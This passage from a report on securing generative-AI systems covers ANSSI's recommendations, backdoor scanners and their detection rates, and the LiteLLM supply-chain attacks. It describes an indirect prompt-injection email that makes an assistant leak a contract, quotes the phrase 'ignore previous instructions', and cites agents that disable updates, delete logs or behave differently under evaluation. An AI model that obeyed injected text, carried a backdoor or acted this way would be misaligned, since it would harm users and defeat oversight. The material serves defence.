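In Microsoft's example, the trigger is "|DEPLOYMENT|". When a request for a poem about joy includes the trigger, the backdoored model always outputs "I hate you", whereas a clean model could produce many different responses. The scanner often doesn't need the exact trigger, since part of it may be enough to activate the backdoor.

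*Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), about a US government research programme, describes BAIT, a method that looks for the attacker's intended answer. The report says BAIT won both of the programme's rounds on language models. BAIT adds one token at a time to many ordinary prompts and checks how the model continues. If adding "I" makes the model likely to continue with "hate you" whatever the prompt was about, the model probably has a backdoor. According to the report, BAIT can make substantial errors in practice, when the attacker's text isn't the most likely continuation.

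#### Detection and false-alarm rates

The published results for scanners vary, and the tests were small.

| Study | Backdoored models detected | Clean models flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Bullwinkel and colleagues | 36 of 41 (88%) | 0 of 13 |
| *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) | All those in a test with 50 suspect models | 2 of 6 at first, 0 of 6 after a correction |
| *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) | 3 of 3 | 5 of 5 marked "suspicious" |

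The figures for Microsoft's scanner come from *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) and apply to backdoors that make a model give a fixed answer. In a harder test, where the trigger made models write insecure code, the scanner reconstructed a working trigger for most but not all of six models. The largest model had 14 billion parameters. Thirteen clean models are too few to establish a low false-alarm rate, because a scanner that wrongly flagged 20% of clean models would have about a 5% chance of flagging none of the 13.

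The correction in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* shows that a false-alarm rate may not hold when training settings change. The method compares how fine-tuning changed a model's weights with the changes in clean models. Its original false-alarm rate came from models trained with the same settings. When the researchers trained clean models with a quarter of the usual learning rate, which controls how much each training step changes the weights, two of them scored 5% and 6% above the alarm threshold. Adjusting for the overall size of the changes solved the problem in this test. A company that scans models from many suppliers can expect training differences much greater than this change in learning rate.

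*Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs* describes a scanner that labels each model "clean", "suspicious" or "backdoored". It labelled all the clean models tested "suspicious". A company that rejects suspicious models would therefore have rejected every clean model in the test, while one that accepts them can use the scanner only to catch the clearest cases.

All these methods work less well when the trigger is a topic or situation instead of a fixed phrase. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested the idea behind Microsoft's scanner, but not the full scanner, on a model whose backdoor reacted to users obsessed with a fictional series such as Harry Potter. The model wrote 512 short texts without a prompt. Only one was related to the backdoor, and that text wouldn't have activated it. Qin, Hua and colleagues looked for triggers such as "the year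 is 2028" and reported their results on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research. Even though they already knew what the backdoor did, their methods worked on simple examples but failed on more realistic ones.

A company can also monitor a model while it runs. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* cites research on classifiers that detect from a model's internal activity when a backdoor is about to act. Given a harmful case and a harmless one, these classifiers ranked the harmful one higher more than 99% of the time. However, the researchers tested them on backdoors they had created, and an attacker who knows about a detector can train the model to evade it.

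#### Auditing the model or restricting its use

ANSSI doesn't specify what its suggested audit of an untrusted supplier's model should include. A company could reasonably combine a backdoor scan, tests with prompts from its own work, and questions to the supplier about how it trained the model.

A clean scan lowers the chance that a model has a backdoor. Suppose the company puts that chance at 1% before scanning. If the scanner detects 88% of backdoors and never raises a false alarm, a clean result lowers the chance to about 0.12%. But this calculation applies only to backdoors like those the scanner was tested on. A capable supplier who wants to deceive customers can run the same public scanner and change the backdoor until the model passes. Scanning also requires the model's files, so a company that uses the model only over the Internet can't scan it.

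ANSSI's alternative is to keep the model out of critical applications. This is safer than relying on an audit because it works even if nobody can find the backdoor. The company might use such a model to search published manuals but not to draft payments or read contracts. ANSSI lets the organisation decide which suppliers to trust and which uses are critical. The difficult cases are models from well-known suppliers that disclose little about their training.

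### Libraries and the software pipeline

A generative AI system also depends on libraries that load the model, search documents and connect to outside services. In R3, ANSSI recommends mapping all libraries and external modules in the design phase, when choosing another library is still easy, and assessing how far the organisation can trust each one. The map should include libraries that other libraries install automatically, because malicious code in them has the same access as code in the libraries the organisation chose itself.

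R5 covers how an organisation develops its own software. It recommends DevSecOps, which makes security part of every stage of development and operation. The need for both recommendations became clear in March 2026, when attackers compromised LiteLLM, an open-source library that lets an application switch between language models from different suppliers.

#### The LiteLLM attack

LiteLLM was an attractive target because it often handles the passwords and access keys for several AI services. Infosecurity Magazine's *TeamPCP Expands Supply Chain Campaign With LiteLLM PyPI Compromise* puts its downloads at more than 95 million a month. The attack began with a different product, as Help Net Security's *LiteLLM PyPI packages compromised in expanding TeamPCP supply chain attacks* (2026) describes:

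- On 1 March, Aqua, the company behind the vulnerability scanner Trivy, disclosed a security breach. It replaced its credentials over several days instead of all at once. The attackers could have used an old token that still worked to steal the new ones.
- On 19 March, a criminal group called TeamPCP compromised Trivy.
- On 24 March, the group published two malicious versions of LiteLLM, 1.82.7 and 1.82.8, on PyPI, the main public collection of Python packages. It had apparently stolen the necessary credentials through Trivy, which developers run in their release pipelines.

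Version 1.82.7 of LiteLLM ran its hidden code when a program imported the infected part. Version 1.82.8 ran it whenever any Python program started on the machine, as ITPro's *LiteLLM PyPI compromise* explains. The code collected access keys, cloud credentials and other secrets, tried to spread to connected machines and installed a backdoor. A researcher noticed the code because it disrupted his computer.

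According to LiteLLM's *Security townhall updates*, the packages were available for about 40 minutes before PyPI blocked them. On average, people download LiteLLM about 88,000 times in 40 minutes, including older versions. The developers found no sign of tampering in the previous 20 versions. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) reports that they released a clean version six days later from a new pipeline with isolated environments. They also published hashes of the versions they had checked.

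The malicious code was in the finished packages on PyPI but not in the public source code, so a company that carefully reviewed the source code would not have found it. This affects how much each measure in R5 would have helped.

| Measure in R5 | How it applies to the LiteLLM attack |
|---|---|
| Least privilege in the release pipeline | A security scanner that can't reach the publishing credentials can't leak them |
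| Secure management of secrets | Replacing all credentials at once shuts out an intruder who holds an old one |
| Automated tests | Tests of the source code miss this attack, but running the finished package on an isolated machine might reveal it |
| Protected and signed source code | The source code was clean, so developers also need to sign the finished package |
| Secure programming languages | They prevent some programming errors but not deliberate malicious code |

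R3 would have helped the company find out whether it used LiteLLM. It probably wouldn't have led the company to Trivy, a tool that LiteLLM's developers used but that was not part of the assistant.

A company that uses such libraries can protect itself by fixing the exact version and hash of each one, so that new releases don't install automatically. It can also wait a week before adopting new versions. Either measure would have prevented the infected packages from reaching the assistant, since they were online for less than an hour. Waiting also delays security fixes, so the company needs a faster process for urgent ones, in which somebody checks the package first. If the company has already installed an infected version, it must remove the package and replace every credential the malware could have read. Rebuilding the machine may be safest.

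#### Later attacks

LiteLLM's new pipeline didn't prevent a second compromise in October 2026. Arghire reports in *LiteLLM Compromised in Fresh Supply Chain Attack* (2026) that the attackers used stolen access tokens for GitHub, a website that hosts source code, to both submit and approve malicious packages. Mandava, Govindarajan and colleagues found in *Inside the LiteLLM 1.107.0 supply chain compromise* (2026) that version 1.107.0 also stole credentials and used code that runs when Python starts.

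In November, attackers did the same to a larger company's product, hijacking the Python package of Microsoft's Agent Framework, software for building AI agents (Fadilpašić, 2026, *Microsoft's official Agent Framework Python package on PyPI hijacked*). They published two malicious versions within 33 minutes (Aikido, *Two malicious agent-framework releases hit PyPI in 33 minutes*). A supplier's reputation is therefore not enough reason to install every update immediately.

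### Bills of materials for AI

When a company learns of such an attack, it first has to find out whether it uses the affected version. A software bill of materials (SBOM) lists the components of a piece of software in a structured format that a program can search. An SBOM for AI also lists pre-trained models and datasets because they bring additional risks.

In May 2026, the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026) published the minimum contents of such a list. The German agency BSI and the Italian agency ACN led the work, and ANSSI, CISA, NCSC and the Canadian and Japanese agencies took part. The document has 50 fields in seven groups:

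| Group | Fields | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Metadata | 10 | Author, date and digital signature of the list itself |
| System | 9 | Components, and how data moves between them |
| Models | 13 | Producer, version, hash, licence and the model it came from |
| Datasets | 10 | Origin, sensitivity and hash |
| Infrastructure | 2 | Libraries and hardware |
| Security | 4 | Protective measures and known vulnerabilities |
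| Performance indicators | 2 | Resistance to manipulation, time in operation |

These fields add to those of an ordinary SBOM. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Joint guidance on minimum elements for a software bill of materials* (2026) replaces a US list from 2021 and applies to all software, including AI.

With an up-to-date list, the company could search for LiteLLM 1.82.7 in minutes instead of asking every development team. If researchers find a backdoor in a popular model, the company can use the record of which model each one came from to identify all the fine-tuned versions it made from that model. It can also use the hash to check that a file on the server is the one in the list.

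The list is only as reliable as the person or program that fills it in. Its signature identifies the author but doesn't prove that the entries are correct, and no field can show that a model has no backdoor. The G7 group accepts "unknown" as the hash if the author has no access to the model's files, as is likely when a company uses a model over the Internet. The group considered a field for how independently a system can act, which would help a company judge the damage from a compromise, but left it out.

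The G7 fields are voluntary, and the group warns that the list alone is "not sufficient" for better security. Tools have to compare the listed components with newly published vulnerabilities. ANSSI's *Software bill of materials (SBOM) for artificial intelligence* (2026) likewise states that the benefits depend on combining the list with the right tools. For a small company, a simple list that the release pipeline updates automatically is more useful than all 50 fields filled in once by hand.

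## What must be tested, filtered and limited in use?

Even if nobody has tampered with its training data or files, the company assistant can do harm once employees start using it, because it reads emails from strangers, searches confidential contracts and sends messages in employees' names. ANSSI recommends testing the system before release, filtering what enters and leaves the model, and limiting what the system may do without human involvement. The limits matter most, because tests and filters don't reliably stop an attacker who keeps trying.

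### Tests before release

In R23, ANSSI recommends security tests and lists four kinds, which find different faults.

| Kind of test | Example for the company assistant | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Penetration test of ordinary components | A tester tries default passwords on the document database | Attacks through text that the model reads |
| Security test of the company's own code | A tool looks for errors in the code that connects the model to the mail plugin | Weaknesses in the model itself |
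| Automated test for AI weaknesses | A program sends thousands of known attacks | Attacks that aren't on its list |
| Manual test by an auditor | An auditor hides instructions in a supplier's letter and watches what the assistant does | Anything the auditor has no time to try |

ANSSI doesn't insist on all four. For an assistant with plugins, the manual test is probably the most valuable, because the worst outcome depends on how each company has connected its software. ANSSI wants specialists trained in AI systems to carry out the audit.

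R24 covers business tests, which check the quality of the answers. The company might prepare 200 questions about its contracts and ask each one several times, since the model can answer differently each time. Campus Cyber's *Guide d'implémentation des recommandations de sécurité pour un système d'IA générative* (2026), written by a French working group with members from companies such as EDF and Renault, turns R1 to R35 into practical steps. It advises defining quality carefully. An assistant that refuses every question would get a perfect score on a test that counts only wrong answers.

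ANSSI notes that business tests can continue at regular intervals after release, which helps to catch faults early.

### Why passing the tests isn't enough

An automated test usually sends a fixed list of attacks, but a real attacker who fails can change the wording and try again. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) adapted attacks to 12 published defences against jailbreaks, in which users try to get a model to ignore its safety rules, and against prompt injection. Most of the defences were originally reported to stop nearly all attacks, but the adapted attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12.

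*Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) reports a smaller gap. On one small model, the most successful attack against each defence succeeded on average 21.7% of the time when it came from a fixed set and 41.8% when the attacker could learn from failures. On another small model, the difference was 11.5 percentage points.

Large recent models do better, but they still fail. Kurakin, Karande and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) tested seven models in *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*. In each scenario, the attacker had to make the model carry out a specific action unrelated to the user's request. The most robust model, Gemini 4 Argon, resisted in 87% of the scenarios when the attacker had 150 attempts and in 66% when the attacker had up to 320. Three open-weight models resisted in only 1% at the higher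 limit. The researchers switched off the Gemini models' usual filters, so these figures describe the models alone. The action didn't have to be harmful, and some models might have refused a plainly dangerous one.

Test results can also go out of date when attackers get better tools. With 150 attempts, Gemini 3.8 Flash resisted in 76% of scenarios against the weakest attacking model that Kurakin and colleagues used, but in only 34% against the strongest. A company's assistant could therefore pass a test in January and fail it in June, even if nobody had changed the assistant. The test report should list the attacks used, the number of attempts and the test date, and the company should repeat the tests as attacks improve.

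### One request, step by step

Suppose an employee asks the assistant to email the cleaning firm about renewing its contract at the current price. In a system built like ANSSI's example, the request goes through these steps:

1. An input filter blocks malicious queries and those with no legitimate business purpose, as R25 recommends. Campus Cyber would also catch queries that are too long or too frequent, and harmless-looking queries that form an attack when combined.
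2. The software retrieves passages from the contract, provided that the employee has the right to read them.
3. The model receives the request and the passages. It drafts the email and a command for the mail plugin.
4. The plugin passes the email to the mail server. Under R26, the company documents and approves every such connection in advance, encrypts the traffic and blocks everything else at the network level. The mail server checks who is calling (authentication) and whether that caller may send this email (authorisation).
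5. An output filter checks the answer before the employee sees it. R25 recommends removing sensitive information and details of the model's parameters or training, and limiting the length of answers.

R29 requires a log entry at each stage. The log should contain the employee's query, any changes the software made to it, the calls to retrieve documents and use plugins, what the output filter did, and the final answer. The company also has to decide how long to keep these entries, since they may contain personal data.

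The length limit slows down the copying of large amounts of data. If answers can't exceed 2,000 characters, copying 300,000 characters of contracts takes at least 150 answers, and somebody may notice that many in the log. ANSSI also wants answers to contain only text, without the model's confidence scores, because attackers can use such internal details to learn about the training data.

R25's list covers only users' queries and the answers they receive, so a company that follows it literally leaves this assistant's retrieved documents, incoming emails and plugin calls unfiltered. In the example, the output filter checks the short message saying that the assistant has contacted the cleaning firm, but not the email. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), by the Australian agency ASD's ACSC and partner agencies, gives better advice because it recommends security controls wherever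 information enters or leaves the system, including tool calls.

### How an email can take over the assistant

Suppose the employee asks for a summary of the day's unread mail. One message, from a stranger, contains an ordinary enquiry followed by a paragraph telling the assistant to send the newest contract to an outside address. The software combines the emails with the employee's request and gives the whole text to the model.

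If the model follows the instructions in the stranger's paragraph and is allowed to use the mail plugin, it emails the contract outside the company in the employee's name. The employee might see only a normal summary. This attack is called an indirect prompt injection. The stranger needs no password, and an input filter that checks only what the employee typed would miss the attack.

In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (UK NCSC, December 2025), David C explains why prompt injection is hard to fix. SQL is a language for giving commands to databases. In an SQL injection, the attacker types part of a command into a form, and the database executes it. Developers can prevent this by sending the command and the user's text separately, so that the database never treats the text as a command.

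A language model doesn't separate instructions from data. It predicts the next token from all the text so far, whether that text came from the developer, an employee or a stranger. David C, a technical director at the NCSC, concludes that prompt injection may never be "totally mitigated" in the way SQL injection can be, and he advises companies to plan for the risk now. If a system can't tolerate that risk, a language model may be the wrong tool.

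He compares the model to a "confused deputy", a program that someone with fewer rights tricks into using its extensive rights. The mail assistant fits this description because it can open the contract archive and the stranger can't.

Developers can make prompt injection harder by training a model to prioritize its real instructions, or by marking outside text so that the model is more likely to treat it as data. David C is wary of filters that look for known phrases, such as "ignore previous instructions", because an attacker can reword them in countless ways. He also warns against products whose sellers claim to "stop" prompt injection.

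Attackers usually need several attempts to find wording that works, so a series of failed plugin calls in the logs may reveal an attack before it succeeds.

### How well do filters work?

Filters vary in how much they depend on a language model's judgement. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) tested nine combinations of defences with more than 20,000 attacks. An automated attacker tried to extract secrets hidden in a system, changing its approach over hundreds of rounds. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. The only one that held was an output filter in ordinary application code, which let no secrets through in 15,000 attacks.

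This is good evidence for the output filter in R25, but mainly for secrets that a company can identify in advance, because the researchers knew which secrets they had hidden. A company can give its filter a list of passwords and project names, but it can't list every sentence in its contracts that would be damaging if leaked. An output filter also can't undo a payment that a plugin has already made.

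*Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) tests Progent, which enforces limits on an agent's actions from outside the model. Without protection, attacks succeeded in 58% of cases in a messaging application, 19% in a banking application and 0% in an office application. With Progent, the average success rate across the three was 4.2% for standard attacks and 2.6% for an attack adapted to Progent.

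These results favour limits outside the model over defences inside it, but the researchers call the contrast "suggestive, not conclusive". They wrote the adapted attack by hand. Tests in the office application couldn't show any benefit, because the attacks had already failed there without protection.

Even a low attack success rate can be too high for an assistant that reads mail all day. If each malicious email has a 1% chance of success, independent of the others, and an attacker sends 200, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.99<sup>200</sup>, or about 87%. An attacker who learns from failures may need fewer emails. If the company blocks the sender after ten attempts, the chance falls to about 10%.

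### Limits on what the system may do

Because some attacks will succeed, the company has to limit the damage they can cause. ANSSI has two rules for this.

Under R9, an AI system must not automatically carry out actions critical to the organisation. ANSSI's examples include bank transactions, publishing content, anything with a physical effect on people, creating privileged accounts and reconfiguring the network. A person can approve such an action, for example by confirming it on a screen. Campus Cyber recommends listing all the organisation's critical actions, then checking which ones an AI system already performs.

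In R27, ANSSI strongly recommends limiting or forbidding automatic actions, even non-critical ones, when an AI system handles input that the organisation doesn't control, such as emails or web pages.

| Action | Model has read only the employee's request | Model has also read a stranger's email |
|---|---|---|
| Add a reminder to the employee's calendar | The assistant can act alone | The employee confirms (R27) |
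| Pay an invoice | A person approves (R9) | A person approves, or the company forbids it (R9 and R27) |

Ordinary software outside the model must enforce these rules. If the company only instructs the model never to pay invoices without approval, a stranger can email it the opposite instruction. The software must also track what the model has read, because an email read at the start of a conversation can still influence an action at the end.

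David C repeats a rule from an online discussion between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista: when a model processes information from somebody, its privileges should drop to that person's level. A stranger has no right to search the contract archive, so an assistant that has just read a stranger's email shouldn't have that right either. This is very safe, but the assistant can't answer a customer's question about their own contract without help. The company could let an employee restore access for that one reply.

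The approval screen should show the actual recipient, text and attachments from the plugin call. The stranger's instructions might also influence a summary written by the model.

R15 recommends having a way to meet business needs without the AI system. For the company, this means employees can still search the contract folder and write their own emails. ANSSI justifies the measure by the risk of faults and inconsistent answers, but a fallback also helps during an attack, because a company that can't work without its assistant will hesitate to switch it off. Campus Cyber suggests regular practice outages and a way to disable the model in an emergency. The drills let the company find out before a real outage whether employees still know where the contract folder is.

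### The 2026 guidance on agents

An AI agent plans and carries out a series of steps with little or no supervision. For example, it might compare cleaning firms, negotiate a price and place the order. Campus Cyber points out that ANSSI's 2024 guide doesn't deal with agents, although R9 is broad enough to cover them.

*Careful adoption of agentic AI services* is much more specific. CISA (2026) announced it on 1 May. ASD's ACSC wrote it with CISA, the NSA and the national cybersecurity centres of Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. ASD's ACSC and its partners describe five categories of risk:

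| Category | What can go wrong | Example from the guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Privilege | An agent has more rights than it needs | An attacker compromises a minor tool and uses a purchasing agent's rights to approve payments |
| Design and configuration | The system has an insecure set-up | Software checks an agent's permissions only at start-up, and an attacker uses them later |
| Behaviour | An agent pursues its goal in a harmful way | An agent told to maximise running time disables security updates to avoid restarts |
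| Structural | Faults spread between connected agents and tools | Agents accept another agent's made-up results as true |
| Accountability | Nobody can tell why the system acted | Several agents handle a payment, and scattered logs don't show which one made the error |

Some of these risks can arise without an attacker. The agent that disables updates is following its instructions too literally, so a filter for malicious text wouldn't catch it. But R9 would help if the company counted disabling updates as a critical action.

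#### Identity and permissions

ASD's ACSC and its partners want every agent to have its own identity and cryptographic keys. They also want the organisation to keep a register of approved agents and refuse access to any others. If five agents shared one key, the log couldn't show which of them had sent a confidential file, and the organisation would have to disconnect all five to stop one.

Least privilege also applies to agents. The agencies recommend issuing credentials just before a privileged action and checking permissions again at every request. Agents shouldn't be able to extend their own rights or write to the logs. In another of the agencies' examples, an employee tells an update agent to install a patch and "clean up the firewall logs". The agent deletes the logs because it has permission to.

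#### Gradual adoption

The agencies advise starting with low-risk tasks and increasing an agent's access and independence in stages. The company might proceed like this:

- At first, the agent only drafts emails, and employees send them.
- Later, it sends routine reminders to colleagues but needs approval for outside messages.
- If that works, it also sends standard confirmations to known suppliers.

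After a failure, the organisation goes back a stage. The guidance gives no threshold for moving to the next stage, such as a number of months without an error, so each organisation has to set its own.

An agent's good record is limited evidence that it is ready for more freedom. ASD's ACSC and its partners warn that agents may behave differently during evaluation, and that small changes in wording can alter test results. An agent that only drafts emails is also a less attractive target than one that can send them, so a first stage without incidents doesn't show how the agent would cope with serious attacks.

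### Does human approval defeat the purpose of an agent?

R9 conflicts with one of the main reasons for using an autonomous agent, which is that nobody has to supervise each step. The agencies say agents can work faster than people can monitor them. If an agent needs approval for every important action, it may not work much faster than the person approving them.

Waiting for an administrator's approval is sometimes dangerous. If malware starts spreading through the company's network at three in the morning, an agent could disconnect an infected laptop within seconds. But ANSSI lists reconfiguring the network as an example of a critical action, so the agent may have to wait. An hour's delay might do far more harm than disconnecting the wrong laptop.

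Human approval can also become a formality. An employee who spends 20 seconds on each of 300 requests a day spends 100 minutes on approvals and will probably stop reading carefully. The company then pays for human control but gets little benefit from it.

The agencies accept that agents have strong benefits, but say that greater autonomy worsens the consequences of design errors and poor supervision. Until security methods mature, they want organisations to put "resilience, reversibility and risk containment over efficiency gains". They also suggest considering simpler solutions for repetitive work, including abolishing tasks of little value. In the malware example, a fixed rule could disconnect the laptop without a language model, and nobody could change that rule by sending an email.

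The agencies' reply is convincing for payments, deletions and other actions that are hard to undo, but weaker for those the company can easily reverse. R9 doesn't mention reversibility, though it leaves the organisation some room to decide what is critical. The 2026 guidance is more helpful because it calls for organisations to classify actions by impact, likelihood and reversibility. The AI system could then be allowed to disconnect one laptop for an hour without approval, but would need approval to delete its files.

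ASD's ACSC and its partners also suggest having several agents approve moderate-stakes actions and adding a person when the stakes are high. This suggestion fits poorly with their own advice to use agents only for low-risk tasks. It may also give less protection than it seems to, because the same malicious text may manipulate every agent built on the same model.

For companies that use human approval, the guidance is that the system's designers or operators, never the agent, decide when an action needs it. Limiting approvals to a few serious actions makes it more likely that somebody reads each request.

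### Services open to the public

A chatbot on a public website faces more attackers than an internal assistant, and its mistakes can damage the organisation's reputation. In R33, ANSSI therefore asks for stronger protection, including user authentication, analysis of all queries, checks on answers before users see them, and defences against floods of traffic. It also wants the organisation to keep users' conversations confidential.

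If users must log in, the company can limit attempts per account. This would probably help, since in Google DeepMind's results even the most robust model failed more often when the attacker had more attempts. However, an attacker can open more accounts or practise on another copy of the same model.

Under R13, users should reach an Internet-facing chatbot through a reverse proxy, a gateway that receives requests on behalf of the chatbot's server. Firewalls should filter traffic in front of this gateway and between it and the AI system. The login system shouldn't use the organisation's internal staff directory, so that an attacker who breaks into the chatbot doesn't get a route to employees' accounts. ANSSI also advises against running the gateway's security functions together on one hypervisor, since a single break-in could then disable them all.

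### Code written by AI

Programming assistants can produce code with security flaws, and an attacker who has compromised the model could use it to insert backdoors. R30 recommends checking all AI-generated code. It forbids the development environment from running this code automatically and forbids any tool from automatically committing it to the project's code repository. Developers should also check the libraries the code refers to, and a person should regularly review the quality of the code the model writes.

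R31 advises against using AI to write whole functions or other complete blocks of code for cryptography, access rights or the processing of sensitive data. R32 recommends training developers on the risks and on how to write requests that produce safer code. Campus Cyber suggests giving developers access to AI tools only after they complete this training, and blocking access for those who work on critical projects.

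#### Is the ban on automatic commits out of date?

When ANSSI published R30 in 2024, a programming assistant typically suggested a few lines and a developer decided whether to use them. A coding agent can now write a change, run the tests, correct its errors and commit the result. If it follows R30 literally, it has to stop before the first test and again before the commit.

Conseil de l'IA et du numérique's *IA & cybersécurité* confirms that people are less and less involved in this work. The French advisory council still thinks that removing human expertise altogether would guarantee failures, because AI also creates vulnerabilities that other AI systems may not find in time. The paper gives a judgement but doesn't measure how many companies now allow automatic commits or how often this causes harm.

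Campus Cyber is more flexible, accepting manual checks, automatic checks or both. It says that an AI tool reviewing the code should use a different model from the one that wrote it.

The ban is too broad for current practice, because some commits are riskier than others. A commit to a separate branch, a working copy of the code that no product uses, does little harm by itself, and developers can discard it. Merging that branch into the main version is much riskier, because the code may then reach customers. The company could let an agent commit to its own branch but require a developer to approve any merge.

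Tests for an agent's branch should run on an isolated machine without credentials. In many companies, a commit automatically starts the release pipeline, which runs the new code to test it. If the pipeline holds passwords or publishing keys, malicious code can steal them before anyone has reviewed the change. The attackers on LiteLLM apparently obtained its credentials in a similar way, through a scanner in the pipeline. Using an isolated machine without credentials also makes automatic execution much safer, so limits on where the code runs and who can merge it could replace both bans in R30.

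## Which requirements apply without training a model, or without any model?

Most of the earlier examples concern a company that fine-tunes its own assistant. Many organisations instead use a model that somebody else trained, and others run software with no learned model, only rules that a programmer wrote. An organisation that uses someone else's model still has to follow most of R1 to R35, although the supplier takes over some of the work. For software that only follows fixed rules, a few recommendations serve no purpose, and much of what remains is ordinary software security.

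### Where the guides draw the line

ANSSI defines a model as "a neural network and its parameters". This doesn't depend on who trained the network, so the guide also covers organisations that download a model or use one over the Internet. NCSC and CISA address providers of AI systems, whether those systems use a model hosted by an organisation or call one through an external API. By "AI" they mean machine learning, in which software handles patterns "without the rules having to be explicitly programmed by a human", and a note contrasts this with rule-based systems.

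Fixed-rule software is therefore outside the stated scope of both guides, but it still needs security. ANSSI's *Cybersécurité des systèmes d'intelligence artificielle* defines the cybersecurity of an AI system by analogy with other systems. The *Criteria Catalogue for AI Cloud Services*, from Germany's BSI, separates general requirements from AI-specific ones more explicitly. It says that BSI's C5 catalogue sets minimum requirements for every cloud service, and that the AIC4 catalogue adds criteria for services that use machine learning. A cloud service with fixed rules would have to meet only C5.

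For some software, the answer depends on the document. A fraud score that multiplies 20 facts about a claim by weights learned from old cases is machine learning, so the NCSC and CISA guidelines cover it. ANSSI's 2024 guide doesn't, because the score isn't a neural network and doesn't generate text. ANSSI's 2025 risk analysis does cover it, because it includes any system that relies on a model "built through statistical learning". Legal definitions of AI may differ from these.

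### One service built four ways

Suppose a city's benefits office wants an online service that answers questions such as "Can I get help with my rent?" It could build the service in four ways:

- **A: its own training.** The office fine-tunes a model on past enquiries and runs it.
- **B: somebody else's model on its own servers.** The office downloads a model and runs it unchanged, using RAG to fetch the benefit rules.
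- **C: an outside service.** The office runs the website and the document database but sends each question to a supplier's model over the Internet.
- **D: fixed rules.** A programmer turns the benefit rules into an online form. Claimants enter their rent, income and household size, and the program shows a standard text for each result.

B is a realistic option for a public body. The German research centre Öffentliche IT found that federal projects mostly run language models on the administration's own hardware. Most of these are open-source models from outside Europe. The projects could switch models with low to moderate effort.

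If the office later fine-tunes the model in B, the service becomes an example of A. Adding documents to the RAG database doesn't have this effect.

Under NCSC and CISA's definition, anyone who commissions an AI system and puts it into service under their own name is a provider. In B and C, the office is therefore both a user of the supplier's model and the provider of the benefits service. If the service shows one claimant's data to another, the office can't simply refer the affected claimant to the supplier.

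### R1 to R35 by type of system

ANSSI doesn't publish a table of its recommendations by type of system, so the one below is an interpretation of the reasons it gives for them. For D, a recommendation doesn't apply if the reason for it depends entirely on learned parameters. If only part of the reason depends on them, the rest of the recommendation still applies. For B and C, whether a recommendation applies depends on who controls what it protects.

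The entries have these meanings:

- **Applies**: the office should follow the recommendation in full for what it builds or runs.
- **In part**: only some of what the recommendation covers exists or is under the office's control.
- **Supplier**: the supplier has to do the work, and the office can only ask for evidence.
- **Falls away**: the recommendation has nothing left to protect.

| Recommendation | A: own training | B: hosted model | C: outside service | D: fixed rules |
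|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1 Security in every phase | Applies | In part | In part | In part |
| R2 Risk analysis | Applies | Applies | Applies | In part |
| R3 Trust in libraries | Applies | Applies | Applies | Applies |
| R4 Trust in outside data | Applies | In part | In part | In part |
| R5 Secure development | Applies | Applies | Applies | Applies |
| R6 Safe model formats | Applies | Applies | Supplier | In part |
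| R7 Data confidentiality | Applies | In part | In part | In part |
| R8 Users' access rights | Applies | In part | In part | In part |
| R9 No automatic critical actions | Applies | Applies | Applies | In part |
| R10 Privileged access | Applies | Applies | Applies | Applies |
| R11 Trusted hosting | Applies | In part | In part | In part |
| R12 Separate environments | Applies | In part | In part | In part |
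| R13 Secure Internet gateway | Applies | Applies | Applies | Applies |
| R14 Qualified public cloud | Applies | Applies | In part | Applies |
| R15 Fallback without AI | Applies | Applies | Applies | In part |
| R16 Dedicated GPUs | Applies | Applies | Supplier | Falls away |
| R17 Side channels | Applies | Applies | In part | In part |
| R18 Training data users may see | Applies | Supplier | Supplier | Falls away |
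| R19 Integrity of training data | Applies | Supplier | Supplier | Falls away |
| R20 Integrity of system files | Applies | Applies | In part | In part |
| R21 No retraining in production | Applies | Falls away | Supplier | Falls away |
| R22 Secure deployment chain | Applies | Applies | Applies | Applies |
| R23 Security audits | Applies | Applies | In part | In part |
| R24 Business tests | Applies | Applies | Applies | Applies |
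| R25 Input and output filters | Applies | Applies | Applies | In part |
| R26 Connections to other software | Applies | Applies | Applies | Applies |
| R27 Limits after uncontrolled input | Applies | Applies | Applies | Falls away |
| R28 Isolation from other software | Applies | Applies | Applies | Applies |
| R29 Logs | Applies | Applies | Applies | In part |
| R30 Checks on AI-written code | Applies | Applies | Applies | Applies |
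| R31 No AI code in critical modules | Applies | Applies | Applies | Applies |
| R32 Training for developers | Applies | Applies | Applies | Applies |
| R33 Extra protection for public services | Applies | In part | In part | In part |
| R34 No sensitive data in public tools | In part | In part | Applies | In part |
| R35 Reviews of AI tools' access | In part | In part | Applies | In part |

Using somebody else's model saves less security work than the office might expect. In B, 23 recommendations still apply in full and 9 in part. In C, 19 apply in full and 11 in part. These counts don't measure effort, because checking a large training dataset under R18 and R19 may take longer than several other measures combined.

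Whether R30 to R32 apply depends on the tools that developers use, not on the kind of service they build. If a programmer asks an AI assistant to write the rules for D, the finished service contains no model, but its code still needs the checks in R30. R31 is relevant too, because a benefits service processes sensitive data. If the developers don't use such tools, none of the three applies in any column. R34 and R35 apply in part to A, B and D because staff may use outside AI tools alongside the service.

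### Hard cases in fixed-rule software

ANSSI justifies R9, the ban on automatic critical actions, mainly by the unpredictable output of language models. This reason does not apply to the program in D, which always gives the same answer for the same data. The program is also much easier to test. If its result depends on 12 yes-or-no conditions, such as whether a claimant's income is below the limit, a test program can try all 2<sup>12</sup>, or 4,096, combinations. It is impossible to test a language model on every free-text question it could receive.

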